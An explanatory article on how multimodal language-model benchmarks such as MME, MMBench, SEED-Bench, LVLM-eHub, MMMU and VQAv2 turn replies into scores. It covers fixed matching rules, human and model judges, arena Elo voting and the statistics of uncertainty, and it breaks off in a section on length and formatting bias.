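# Multiple-choice and free-form grading in benchmarks for multimodal language models

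## How a model's reply becomes a benchmark score

A multimodal language model takes text and images, and sometimes video, as input and replies in text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of images and questions with a procedure for turning each model's replies into a score. The two main formats are multiple-choice and free-form. In a multiple-choice question, the model chooses from a fixed list of options, one of which is correct, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. A yes/no question is a multiple-choice question with two options. In a free-form question, the model answers in its own words, and either a fixed rule or a judge (a person or another language model) decides whether, or to what extent, the answer is correct.

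MME, MMBench, SEED-Bench, LVLM-eHub and MMMU all appeared in 2023, when models that could chat about pictures were new. Only LVLM-eHub relies mainly on free-form answers. The others use fixed options to avoid disagreement between graders, since two people can judge the same free-form answer differently. Fixed options alone don't make a score trustworthy, because it can still change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the rule for reading the reply.

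### One question, from image to ranking

One sample question in *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is how many apples and how many bananas are in a picture of fruit. The options are (A) 4 apples and 2 bananas, (B) 3 apples and 3 bananas, (C) 2 apples and 4 bananas, and (D) 4 apples and 1 banana. The correct option is A.

The model receives a prompt containing the image, the question, the lettered options and perhaps an instruction about how to reply. The wording of the prompt can change the score substantially. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LVLM-eHub*, found that changing the prompt raised one model, VPGTrans, from 19.66 to 48.13 on a captioning dataset. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, a benchmark of college-level questions, used each model's default prompt where it had one, and otherwise tried several and kept the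 one that worked best on a validation set. Tailored prompts show each model closer to its best, but the models are then compared under different instructions. A single prompt avoids this problem but may suit some models better than others.

A model may reply to a multiple-choice question with "A", with a description such as "I can see four apples next to two bananas", or with a paragraph that fits none of the options. A program or a second language model then has to work out which option the reply stands for, a step called choice extraction. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) skips the written reply and uses likelihood ranking, which computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

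A multiple-choice question earns 1 point if the model chooses the correct option and 0 otherwise. MMBench also uses circular evaluation, which repeats the question with the options rotated and gives the point only if the model chooses correctly every time.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the points are averaged. SEED-Bench's overall accuracy is the share of all its questions that a model gets right. Of its 19,242 questions, 4,649 ask where an object is and 85 ask about text in the image, so location makes up 24% of the score and reading less than half a percent. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead gives every subtask a maximum of 200 points, whether it has 20 images or 200. It asks two yes/no questions about each image, and a subtask's score is the percentage of questions right plus the percentage of images with both questions right. Two correct answers about one picture of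 computer code therefore add 10 points to a model's total, while two correct answers about one landmark add 1.

The last step is to rank the models, which discards the size of the gaps between their scores. On SEED-Bench's first leaderboard, MultiModal-GPT ranks eleventh with 33.15% and OpenFlamingo twelfth with 33.14%, a difference of about two questions.

Without answer options, the prompt just asks how many apples and bananas there are. Similarly, the counting test of Xu and colleagues asks "How many [obj] are there in the image?" and compares the reply with the recorded number. A model might answer "four apples and two bananas", "4 and 2", "four apples and a couple of bananas", or only "four apples". If the reference answer, the one recorded as correct, is "4 apples and 2 bananas", a program that requires exactly those words rejects all four replies. A person would probably accept the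 first three and might give the last one half a point, even though the models' counting is the same under either grading method.

Answer options can help a model get a question right when it knows only part of the answer. Suppose a question asks how many apples and bananas are in an image, and only options A and D list four apples. A model that counts four apples but cannot make out the bananas can rule out B and C and then has an even chance of guessing correctly. In the free-form version, the same model gets the question wrong, or gets half credit if the judge is lenient.

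### Subjectivity, instability, strictness and validity

Subjectivity is how much a score depends on the judge's own view of what counts as a good answer. One judge may give "four apples" half a point, and another may score it differently. Instability is change in a score or ranking caused by something that should not matter, such as a new version of the judge, a different order of the options or a different prompt layout. Strictness is how closely a reply must match the reference answer or an expected format to count as correct. Liu and colleagues give the example of an older test that marks "bicycle" wrong because the reference answer is "bike". Such a rule involves no subjectivity when it runs, but it gives the same wrong verdict every time.

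A score is valid if it measures the ability the benchmark was designed to measure, and a stable score can still be invalid. For example, if the correct option is A in 70 of 100 counting questions, a model that always replies "A" scores 70. It will score 70 again on another day, with another judge or with another prompt, because its reply never varies and needs no interpretation. A model that actually counts and gets 60 questions right ranks below it. Reordering the options would expose the problem.

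On the MME benchmark, GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, scored 0.00 on the 340 yes/no questions about celebrities. Random guessing would have got about half of them right, so ignorance cannot explain the zero, but refusal to answer probably does. On MMBench, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4V declined to answer 1.8% of the time, and that 74% of the questions it declined were about recognising celebrities. The zero is not a valid measure of whether the model can recognise a face, even if repeated tests would reproduce it, but it is a fair measure of whether a user would get the name. The distinction matters for the ranking because the subtask was worth up to 200 points, and GPT-4V finished tenth in perception, 212 points behind the leader.

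### Agreement rate and rank correlation

To test whether a cheap judge can replace a careful one, researchers usually report an agreement rate, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the cheap judge can detect wrong replies. If 90 of 100 replies are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human grader 90% of the time.

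Measured agreement also depends on which replies are counted. In the first version of MMBench, ChatGPT picked the same option as human readers for 87% of ambiguous replies. Li and colleagues cite this as "only 87.0% alignment rate" when they explain why they chose another method, but they don't mention that the figure covers only ambiguous replies. Agreement over all replies, many of which were just a letter, must have been higher.

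The agreement rate also doesn't show how the disagreements are distributed across models. Two judges who agree on 95% of replies will produce nearly the same ranking if their disagreements are spread evenly, but if the disagreements all favour one model, that model gains five points or more.

For rankings the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, a number from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order). With *n* models and no ties, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, square it, add up the squares and compute

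ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The eight models in Xu and colleagues' published results can be ranked by their average scores on perception tasks, which are marked by fixed rules, or by an online arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies. InstructBLIP was first on the perception tasks and sixth in the arena, and BLIP2 was second and eighth. The squared rank differences over all eight models add up to 88, which gives a rank correlation of ρ = 1 − 528/504, or about −0.05, so one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other. Eight models is a small sample. The visitors also asked their own questions, so the figure reflects the change of questions as well as the change of judge.

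Rank correlation also doesn't reflect errors that leave the order of the models unchanged. A judge that scores every model ten points too low still has a rank correlation of 1.

### Why the designers chose as they did

Fu and colleagues rejected scoring by GPT or by hand because of possible "inaccuracy and subjectivity". Instead, they ended every question with "Please answer yes or no". They had first tried multiple-choice questions but dropped them because they doubted that the models of the time could follow such complex instructions.

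Liu and colleagues call human evaluations "inherently biased". They add that a different group of annotators may not reproduce a result, and that paying annotators after every experiment is expensive. They also criticize exact matching because it produces false negatives, such as marking "bicycle" wrong when the reference answer is "bike". To avoid both problems, they use multiple-choice questions and have a language model extract the choice from each reply.

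Li and colleagues repeat the criticism that human and GPT judges bring "increased subjectivity". They also criticize earlier fixed-option benchmarks, arguing that having fewer than 3,000 questions "introduces instability in the evaluation statistics".

Xu and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties and turned to human judges, though they concede that human evaluation is slow. They regard the evaluation of replies as "an open-ended problem", found that a standard captioning metric gave a near-zero score to accurate descriptions in an unfamiliar style, and objected that a GPT judge "is blind to the image". Yue and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, with a few short free-form ones, "to strike a balance between complexity and practicality".

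| Benchmark | Authors | Year | Questions | Answer type | Who or what decides correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Fu and colleagues | 2023 | 2,374 | Yes/no | Fixed rule applied to the "yes" or "no" in the reply |
| MMBench | Liu and colleagues | 2023 | 2,974 (over 3,000 in the revised version) | Multiple-choice, two to four options | Comparison with the recorded option, after a program or language model extracts the choice |
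| SEED-Bench | Li and colleagues | 2023 | 19,242 | Multiple-choice, four options | Comparison of the model's most probable option with the recorded one |
| LVLM-eHub | Xu and colleagues | 2023 | No single total (47 existing datasets, plus the arena) | Mostly free-form, some yes/no and multiple-choice | Fixed rules for most datasets, a language model for a few, people for planning tasks and the arena |
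| MMMU | Yue and colleagues | 2023 | 11,550 | 10,861 multiple-choice, 689 free-form | Fixed rules, with a random pick if a multiple-choice reply contains no valid option |

The figure for MME is the sum of the subtask sizes in its own paper, 1,187 images with two questions each, or 2,374 questions. Li and colleagues give two other figures, 2,194 in their comparison table and 2,914 in their text. Their table also lists LVLM-eHub only as a benchmark with human evaluation, which is true of its arena and one user study but not of most of its 47 datasets.

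### Does a larger benchmark give a steadier score?

The argument about size is one that arithmetic can test. Treat the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, as Miller does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). A model with true accuracy *p* scores 1 on a question with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so one question has variance p(1 − p). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy:

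SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.4 points for 82 questions, 0.9 for 2,974 and 0.35 for 19,242. The developers of the model mPLUG-Owl built the 82-question free-form test, and Liu and colleagues criticise it for its small scale and reliance on human graders. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors to each side, so a score of 60 on that test is compatible with anything from 49 to 71, which justifies the complaint about size.

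SEED-Bench's size gives it much less of an advantage over MMBench. It has six and a half times as many questions, but its standard error is only about half a point lower, on a leaderboard that runs from 26.75% to 53.37%. It still cannot separate eleventh place from twelfth. The large total also doesn't help with the separate leaderboards for each ability. The one for reading text has only 85 questions, so its standard error is about 5 points at 60% accuracy, hardly better than that of the 82-question test.

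The simple formula can overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because all models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. Suppose two models score 60% and 61% on 2,974 questions. If their results are treated as separate samples, the 1-point gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the two models differ in correctness on only a tenth of the questions, a paired analysis, which uses only those questions, gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

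The formula also understates uncertainty for other reasons. Questions that share an image or a passage of text tend to go right or wrong together, so they carry less information than their number suggests. On two popular tests, Miller found that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard error. Scores also vary from run to run when a model draws its words at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. In its re-analysis of a public comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

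Adding questions reduces the random error discussed so far, but not errors in the scoring procedure. The two can be roughly compared using data from Yue and colleagues, who examined 150 questions that GPT-4V got wrong on MMMU. They traced 2% of these errors to faulty reference answers and 1% to faulty extraction of the model's answer, four or five cases in total. GPT-4V's accuracy was 55.7%, so if the sample is representative, bad scoring lowered its score by about 1.3 points. The standard error on the 10,500 test questions is about 0.5 points. Ten times as many questions would reduce it to about 0.15 but leave the 1.3 unchanged.

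## Checking free-form answers against a reference by fixed rules

A fixed text rule is a short program that compares a reply with one or more reference answers and returns a score. It is the oldest way to grade free-form answers about images, and its scoring errors are the easiest to trace. The rule can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

### VQA accuracy

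The best-known rule comes from Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, which introduced a large dataset of questions about photographs and drawn scenes. Ten people answered each question. Their instructions asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers were a single word. A model's answer scores

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1),

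so any answer that at least three people gave earns full marks. Before comparing, the program converts everything to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

Suppose the picture shows a bicycle, eight annotators wrote "bicycle" and two wrote "bike". The reply "A bicycle." scores 1, because the program strips the article and the full stop. The reply "bike" scores 2/3, but it would score 1/3 if only one annotator had written "bike" and 0 if none had. "There is a bicycle" scores 0 in all these cases.

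The computation used in practice, described in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), is slightly different. It leaves out one annotator at a time, applies the formula to the other nine and averages the ten results. If two annotators answered "bike", leaving out one of them gives 1/3 and leaving out anyone else gives 2/3, so the reply scores (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3)/10 = 0.6. The score for "bike" therefore depends on how many annotators chose that word, with one match scoring 0.3, three scoring 0.9, and four or more scoring 1.

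Agrawal and colleagues considered softer rules that give credit for similar meaning, but rejected them because they often group words that a grader needs to keep apart, such as "left" and "right". Later evidence supports that decision. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) compared several automatic scores with human verdicts on about 22,100 answers. VQA accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human verdicts, while BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, reached only 0.31. A version of VQA accuracy that tolerates small spelling differences reached 0.64.

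### Word overlap and captions

Exact matching works poorly for captions because two people rarely describe a picture in the same words, so caption benchmarks measure overlap with human captions instead. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a widely used overlap score. It reduces every word to its stem, then lists the single words and short phrases in the model's caption and in each human caption of the same image. Each word or phrase gets a weight that grows with its frequency in the caption and shrinks with the number of images whose human captions contain it, so "tiara" counts for much more than "a". The score is the average cosine similarity between the weights for the model's caption and those for each human caption. The similarity is 0 if two captions share no words and 1 if their weights are proportional. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, that limits the credit for repeating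 a phrase and penalises captions whose length differs from that of the human ones.

Xu and colleagues published two captions that show how scoring by fixed rules can fail. For a photograph of a tiara, the model wrote "The image features a close-up view of a small, sparkling tiara." Its CIDEr score was 0.001, although the human captions include "A tiara is sitting on a grey surface." A caption describing a "large, messy, and delicious-looking cheeseburger" also got 0.001, although one of the human captions was "This large cheese burger has bacon on it." When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the most elaborate human caption of the tiara as a reference, it rated the model's caption between 7 and 9 and the other human captions 5 or 6. GPT-3.5 could not see the picture, so its ratings are better evidence that the caption was well worded than that it was accurate.

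Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to style. Models trained on chat-like instruction data pick up its common phrases, such as "The image features", which lower their scores on a metric based on phrases shared with the reference. The benchmark's results fit this explanation. On the captioning dataset NoCaps, BLIP2 had the highest CIDEr score of the eight models, 48.58, and mPLUG-Owl the lowest, 28.30, but in the arena mPLUG-Owl came first and BLIP2 last.

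However, style probably does not fully explain a score as low as 0.001. Three of the five human captions contain "tiara", a rare word with a high weight, and that overlap alone should earn more than 0.001. The program may have calculated the weights from very few images. With a single image, every phrase in the human captions appears in 100% of the images, so its rarity weight is log 1 = 0 and every caption scores 0. The examples show that the score can badly misjudge a good caption, but they are weak evidence of how large the penalty usually is.

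### The VQAv2 experiment

In January 2025, Zhang, Su and colleagues reported a larger test in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*. They ran 12 models on VQAv2, version 2 of the VQA dataset, and scored the replies with its official code. They prompted each model to answer "with short words or phrases if possible". People then checked the replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o that had not received full marks, and corrected the scores where the code had graded them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues used these corrections to develop a second grader, which prompts GPT-4o to judge whether a reply means the same as the reference answer. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.95.

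GPT-4o's accuracy was 32% under the official rule and 88% after correction. About 66% of its recorded errors were grading failures. These figures don't quite agree, since correcting 66% of the errors would raise accuracy to only about 77%, and reaching 88% would require correcting 82% of them. Either way, most of the recorded errors were correct answers.

Six published examples show what went wrong, all of them replies that scored 0 under the rule:

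| Question | Reference answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the man's left hand holding? | chin | On his chin. |
| How many sinks are there? | 2 | Two sinks. |
| What is the light source? | street lights | Streetlights |
| What is the horse jumping over? | log | Log fence |
| Where is the train going? | svanemollen | Svanemøllen |
| What colors are on this train? | blue and yellow and silver | Blue, yellow, and silver. |

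The program did turn "Two" into "2", but "2 sinks" is still a different string from "2".

The official rule and the GPT-4o grader also ranked the 12 models very differently, and their Spearman rank correlation was 0.09. With so few models, unrelated rankings often produce correlations of up to 0.3 in either direction by chance, so the result cannot rule out a modest relationship. But Zhang and colleagues found similarly low correlations on two other datasets, 0.19 on OKVQA and 0.00 on VizWiz.

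The second grader, GPT-4o, also calls for some caution because it was grading its own answers. The human corrections covered those answers, so there is less evidence that it grades other models equally well. Still, a moderate bias in the grader could not plausibly explain a 56-point gap, given that human readers accepted answers like "Two sinks."

### How much of the gap comes from prompting?

A defender of the rule could say that the experiment tested models on a format they had never learned. VQA accuracy dates from a time when researchers trained models on the dataset, and those models learned to reply "2" because the annotators had written "2". GPT-4o instead learned to be helpful in conversation. On this view, the 32% results from a loose instruction, and a stricter one ("reply with one word or a number") would have recovered most of the loss.

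Mañas and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared BLIP, an older model trained on question-answer pairs, with two newer systems, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, that had no such training. On VQAv2, the correlation between VQA accuracy and human verdicts was 0.85 for BLIP's answers, 0.72 for BLIP-2's and 0.66 for PromptCap's. On OK-VQA it was about 0.70 for BLIP and 0.48 for the other two. Part of the difference comes from the quality of the answers rather than their format. People gave BLIP's answers an average score of 0.53, against 0.76 for the newer systems, and an exact-match rule is good at rejecting wrong answers. Training also did not help on a dataset with only one reference answer per question, where the correlation was 0.42 for BLIP and 0.41 for BLIP-2.

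Their breakdown of false negatives suggests a limit to what prompting can fix. They sorted by cause 400 answers that at least four of five human raters had accepted but that scored below 0.5 under the rule. Some answers have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Share | Two answers that do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers are right | 34.25% | "balance" and "pushing" (what are the sticks for?) |
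| More or less detail, or more words | 27.75% | "right" and "on the right" |
| Synonyms | 21.0% | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
| Vague question or generic answer | 18.0% | "many" and a number (how many sheep are there?) |
| Same word in another form | 5.75% | "rectangle" and "rectangular" |

A stricter prompt can shorten "on the right" to "right", but the model still wouldn't know which of several correct answers or synonyms the annotators chose. A large share of the false negatives in this sample would therefore remain even if the model followed the format perfectly. GPT-4o's replies may be different, since four of the six examples above are mainly a matter of phrasing. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a stricter prompt, so their data can't be used to work out how much of the 56 points is due to the prompt and how much to the grading rule.

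The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark should measure. Mañas and colleagues object to reshaping a model's answers to fit the reference answers, a practice they attribute to a flawed metric. VQAv2 exists to test whether a model understands a picture, so a ranking that mostly reflects how closely models match the writing style of annotators from 2015 is not valid for that purpose, whatever the prompt. Failing to give a one-word reply is still a real fault when a user wants one. Some designers think a strict prompt does not remove the need for a tolerant comparison. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) typically required a single word or label in *PENDULUM*, a benchmark of how easily a user's hints sway a model, but still had GPT-5 compare the reply with the reference, because they consider string matching "fragile and prone to false negatives".

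### Numbers and short strings

Fixed rules need almost no compute and always give the same reply the same score. Anyone can read the code to see why an answer failed. Rules are also fairly accurate when the reference answers are short and definite. In *TinyLVLM-eHub*, a reduced version of LVLM-eHub, Shao, Lei and colleagues (2023) had people grade the replies of 12 models on five datasets with short answers. Word matching agreed with the human graders on 86.3% of replies, 2.6 points less than a ChatGPT-based judge. For Google's Bard, word matching agreed with the human graders on 92.0% of replies, and the judge on 86.4%.

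Questions about charts are a natural home for rules, because the answer is often a number. The usual rule accepts a numeric answer ŷ for a reference value *y* if

|ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ 0.05,

that is, if it is within 5%. The margin allows for the difficulty of reading a value off an axis. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), ChartQA, PlotQA, ChartBench and several other chart projects all use it. Accuracy rises when the margin is wider, as expected, but the system that paper introduces stayed in first place at every margin tested.

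A 5% margin is too loose for years. If the reference is 2008, any year from 1908 to 2108 passes. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires years to match exactly and keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. It also requires an exact match for multiple-choice and true/false questions. Text answers get a score based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. The program divides this number by the length of the longer string, subtracts the result from 1, and gives 0 if the strings differ too much. "Svanemøllen" would get about 0.91 instead of 0, since one letter in eleven differs.

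Such rules were still in use in late 2026. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) reports results on ChartQA and ChartQAPro with the 5% margin. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), a dataset of infographic charts, has one of the more elaborate checkers:

- For text, it ignores case and accepts a reply that equals or contains the reference answer. Otherwise it computes a similarity ratio between the two strings and requires at least 0.8.
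- For numbers, it converts units, percentages and magnitudes (such as thousands and millions) before comparing. The margin is 5% for some questions and 0.1% for others.
- For lists, it requires the right order and length if the question asks for an ordered answer.
- An empty reply, or one that breaks off before the final answer, counts as wrong.

"Bike" still fails to match "bicycle" under these rules. The two words are four single-character edits apart, more than half the length of the longer word, and their similarity ratio is about 0.55. Rules that tolerate spelling differences help with typing variants, but synonyms are usually spelled too differently to match.

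### Wrong answers that a rule accepts

Loosening a rule to catch more correct answers also lets in wrong ones. In ChartGalaxy++, "North Korea" and "South Korea" have a similarity ratio of about 0.82 and so count as a match. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, accepts any reply that contains the reference. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this rule as a formula. Taken literally, the rule accepts "female" when the reference is "male" and "12" when the reference is "2".

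Checking whether a reply contains the reference answer also rewards hedging. For image classification, Xu and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the name of the right class. Shao and colleagues show a reply that contradicts itself and mentions every possible option. Word matching marks it as correct, though a person would see that the model had not answered.

VQA accuracy also produces false positives, because it gives credit to any answer that enough annotators wrote. If three annotators answer "yes" and seven answer "no", the basic formula gives full marks to both answers. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, calculated that a model replying "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71%, although "yes" was the majority answer to 58% of them.

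Under VQA accuracy, false positives seem to be much rarer than false negatives. Mañas and colleagues found that people accepted 3,601 answers (16.33%) that the rule scored below 0.5, and unanimously or almost unanimously rejected only 379 (1.72%) that it scored above 0.5. The researchers attribute those 379 to disagreement between the new raters and the original annotators. A containment rule would change this balance, because every extra word in a reply is another chance to include the reference answer. A wordy model loses points under exact matching but can gain them under containment, so its ranking depends on which rule the benchmark uses.

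## Human judges and pairwise voting

A person who grades free-form answers can look at the picture and accept "On his chin." for "chin" without a list of permitted wordings. Liu and colleagues decided against human judges but grant that people can match an answer to the reference when the words differ, and that they tend to weigh several qualities of an answer together. The objections described earlier are bias, cost, and results that another group of annotators may not reproduce. How serious these are depends partly on whether the designers ask people to grade an answer on a scale or choose the better of two.

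### Grades on a scale

In *mPLUG-Owl*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023) built OwlEval, an 82-question test, to compare their new model with existing ones. The questions are based on 50 images and range from reading flowcharts to creative writing. Of the images, 46 came from work on other systems, including 21 from MiniGPT-4. The team graded every answer from A (best) to D. Their model, mPLUG-Owl, earned 66 grades of A or B, and its closest rival, MiniGPT-4, earned 54.

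mPLUG-Owl scored 80% and MiniGPT-4 scored 66%. The gap is slightly more than two standard errors if the two sets of grades count as separate samples, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. A more serious problem is that the people who built one of the models set the boundary between a B and a C. Lowering six borderline mPLUG-Owl answers from B to C and raising six MiniGPT-4 answers from C to B would erase the gap.

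Xu and colleagues used a rating scale in only one part of LVLM-eHub. They asked eight models to write plans for six household scenes from VirtualHome, a simulated home, then removed the models' names and shuffled the plans. Fifteen participants rated each plan from 1 to 5 on object recognition, spatial relationships, conciseness, reasonableness, and whether someone could carry it out. To combine the five dimensions, the researchers divided each score by the best model's score on that dimension and averaged the results.

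LLaMA-Adapter V2 came first with 0.922. BLIP2 had the best score for conciseness, 3.25, and the worst on the other four dimensions. The designers weighted all five dimensions equally, but the overall result depends little on how much conciseness counts. Leaving it out would swap two pairs of neighbouring models and keep the other four in place.

Graders can agree closely when they have clear criteria. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from a Japanese national school exam. Two authors marked the free-form answers using the official conditions for a correct answer and examples of right and wrong answers. On the ten science questions, they agreed on an average of 91% of each model's answers, but on only 70% of GPT-4o's.

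Agreement is hard to interpret with so few questions. On the ten maths questions, the two graders agreed on 70% of GPT-5's answers and gave it an average mark of 85%, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0. This is possible only if one grader passed all ten answers and the other passed seven. As with the earlier example of a judge that accepts everything, the 70% agreement is no evidence that the two applied the same standard.

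### Votes between anonymous models

The arena of Xu and colleagues draws two of its eight models at random. The designers had planned to pair models with similar ratings, as in a chess tournament, but decided against it because there were so few models. The visitor uploads an image, asks any question, and sees both answers side by side without the models' names. The chat ends after one round, because longer conversations needed too much computing power. The visitor then votes for "Model A", "Model B", "Tie" or "Both are bad", without needing a scale or a reference answer.

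The votes update an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A gap of 400 points means that the stronger model's odds of winning are ten to one. After the vote, A's new rating is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. "Both are bad" has no natural place in the formula, since it is a verdict on how good the answers are and Elo only records which is better.

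In one of the two rankings that Xu and colleagues published, mPLUG-Owl leads with 1027.0 and InstructBLIP is sixth with 1003.7. The 23.3-point gap gives mPLUG-Owl an expected result of 1/(1 + 10^(−23.3/400)), or about 0.53, against InstructBLIP. If InstructBLIP wins their next comparison and K is 32, mPLUG-Owl loses 32 × 0.53, or about 17 points, and InstructBLIP gains the same amount and moves ahead. With K set to 4, the same vote narrows the gap by only about 4 points.

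### How many votes a ranking needs

A 53% win rate is hard to tell from a coin toss. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, and the lead here is 3.35 percentage points. For the lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold,

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0335)² ≈ 850 votes

on that one pair. The arena had collected 634 votes by June 3, 2023 and 1,425 by June 13. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each pair had about 51 votes.

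That comparison is a little unfair to the arena, because its ratings also use indirect evidence. If mPLUG-Owl beats Otter more often than InstructBLIP does, that is some evidence that mPLUG-Owl is better than InstructBLIP. With eight models of similar strength and equal votes for every pair, pooling all the results reduces the votes needed per pair by a factor of four, to about 210, or about 6,000 in total. At 1,425 votes, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 24 points, as large as the gap in the example. These votes are enough to separate first place from last, which are 78 points apart, but not to reliably rank second to sixth place, which lie within 18 points of each other.

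The ranking changed between June 3 and June 13. Xu and colleagues name five models that were in the top three of at least one of the two lists. One of them, VPGTrans, was in the top three of one list and seventh in the other. Random variation is enough to explain a change of that size.

Elo adds some instability because it processes votes one at a time and gives the latest ones the most influence. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such a score never settles on a model's true strength, even when the model has one, whereas a score fitted to all the votes at once does. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the expected result but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Shuffling the votes then leaves the ranking mostly unchanged, according to *Chatbot Arena and the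 Elo rating system* (2024).

Later arenas collected many more votes. Chatbot Arena, a voting site for text models, began accepting images in June 2024 and collected 17,429 votes on image questions in about two weeks, according to LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024). By the same arithmetic as above, the number of votes needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Telling apart two models separated by 23 points takes about 14,000 votes in an arena of 17 models and about 85,000 in an arena of 100.

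### Why InstructBLIP did poorly in the arena

InstructBLIP led five of the six ability categories that Xu and colleagues tested with standard datasets and household plans, but ranked sixth in the arena. They attribute the difference to overfitting. InstructBLIP's developers had tuned it on 16 million question-answer pairs from 13 datasets, so it does well on similar questions and poorly on the open-ended ones that visitors ask.

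Another explanation is that voters and datasets reward different things. The fixed rules described above favour a short reply in the annotators' words, while a visitor may prefer a fuller one. The household study offers a rough check, because it measured conciseness for the same eight models:

| Model | Arena rating | Conciseness of plans (1–5) | Average on perception datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
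| mPLUG-Owl | 1027.0 | 1.48 | 0.831 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1021.3 | 1.62 | 0.727 |
| Otter | 1013.2 | 1.86 | 0.661 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 1010.2 | 2.04 | 0.813 |
| LLaVA | 1009.7 | 1.86 | 0.615 |
| InstructBLIP | 1003.7 | 2.48 | 0.928 |
| VPGTrans | 974.3 | 1.76 | 0.563 |
| BLIP2 | 949.4 | 3.25 | 0.858 |

The two models with the wordiest plans came first and second in the arena, and the model with the most concise plans came last. The rank correlation between wordiness and arena position is about 0.72, far above the −0.05 found earlier for the perception datasets. This is only suggestive, because there are just eight models and writing plans is a different task from answering visitors' questions. Wordier models may also have been better in other ways.

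Overfitting and a difference in taste could both contribute. Separating their effects would require changing one thing at a time, for example by asking voters to compare the models' answers to the original dataset questions. If InstructBLIP still lost, overfitting could not be the reason, because the model would be answering the kind of question it was trained on.

The votes also show that the ranked models were weak. Visitors chose "Both are bad" in 21.8% of comparisons by June 3 and 22.0% by June 13. This was one of the few results that barely changed between the two dates, and the ratings do not include it.

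### How far voters agree

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 30,000 votes on image questions from Chatbot Arena, covering 17 models and about 14,000 users. They also had four doctoral students serve as expert judges on a sample of 516 comparisons. On 100 comparisons that three of these experts labelled, users and experts picked the same winner 72% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 56% and 59%.

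Ordinary users were therefore almost as close to the experts as the experts were to one another, and with 100 comparisons the difference could be chance. But 77% is not high when guessing would give 50%. People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten participants judged the same pairs of text answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

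Noisy votes can still produce a fairly stable ranking, because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of votes. When Chou and colleagues computed ratings from the experts' labels alone, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the one from the users' votes. This partly answers the objection of Liu and colleagues that different annotators would give different results. Individual verdicts often change, but the order of the models changes much less. However, averaging doesn't remove a preference that most voters share and that has little to do with the quality of the answer.

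### Length and formatting

The main suspects are length and formatting. Some visitors may not read both answers carefully, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government arena for text models, and may go by length, tone or layout instead. To measure this, researchers add style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f).

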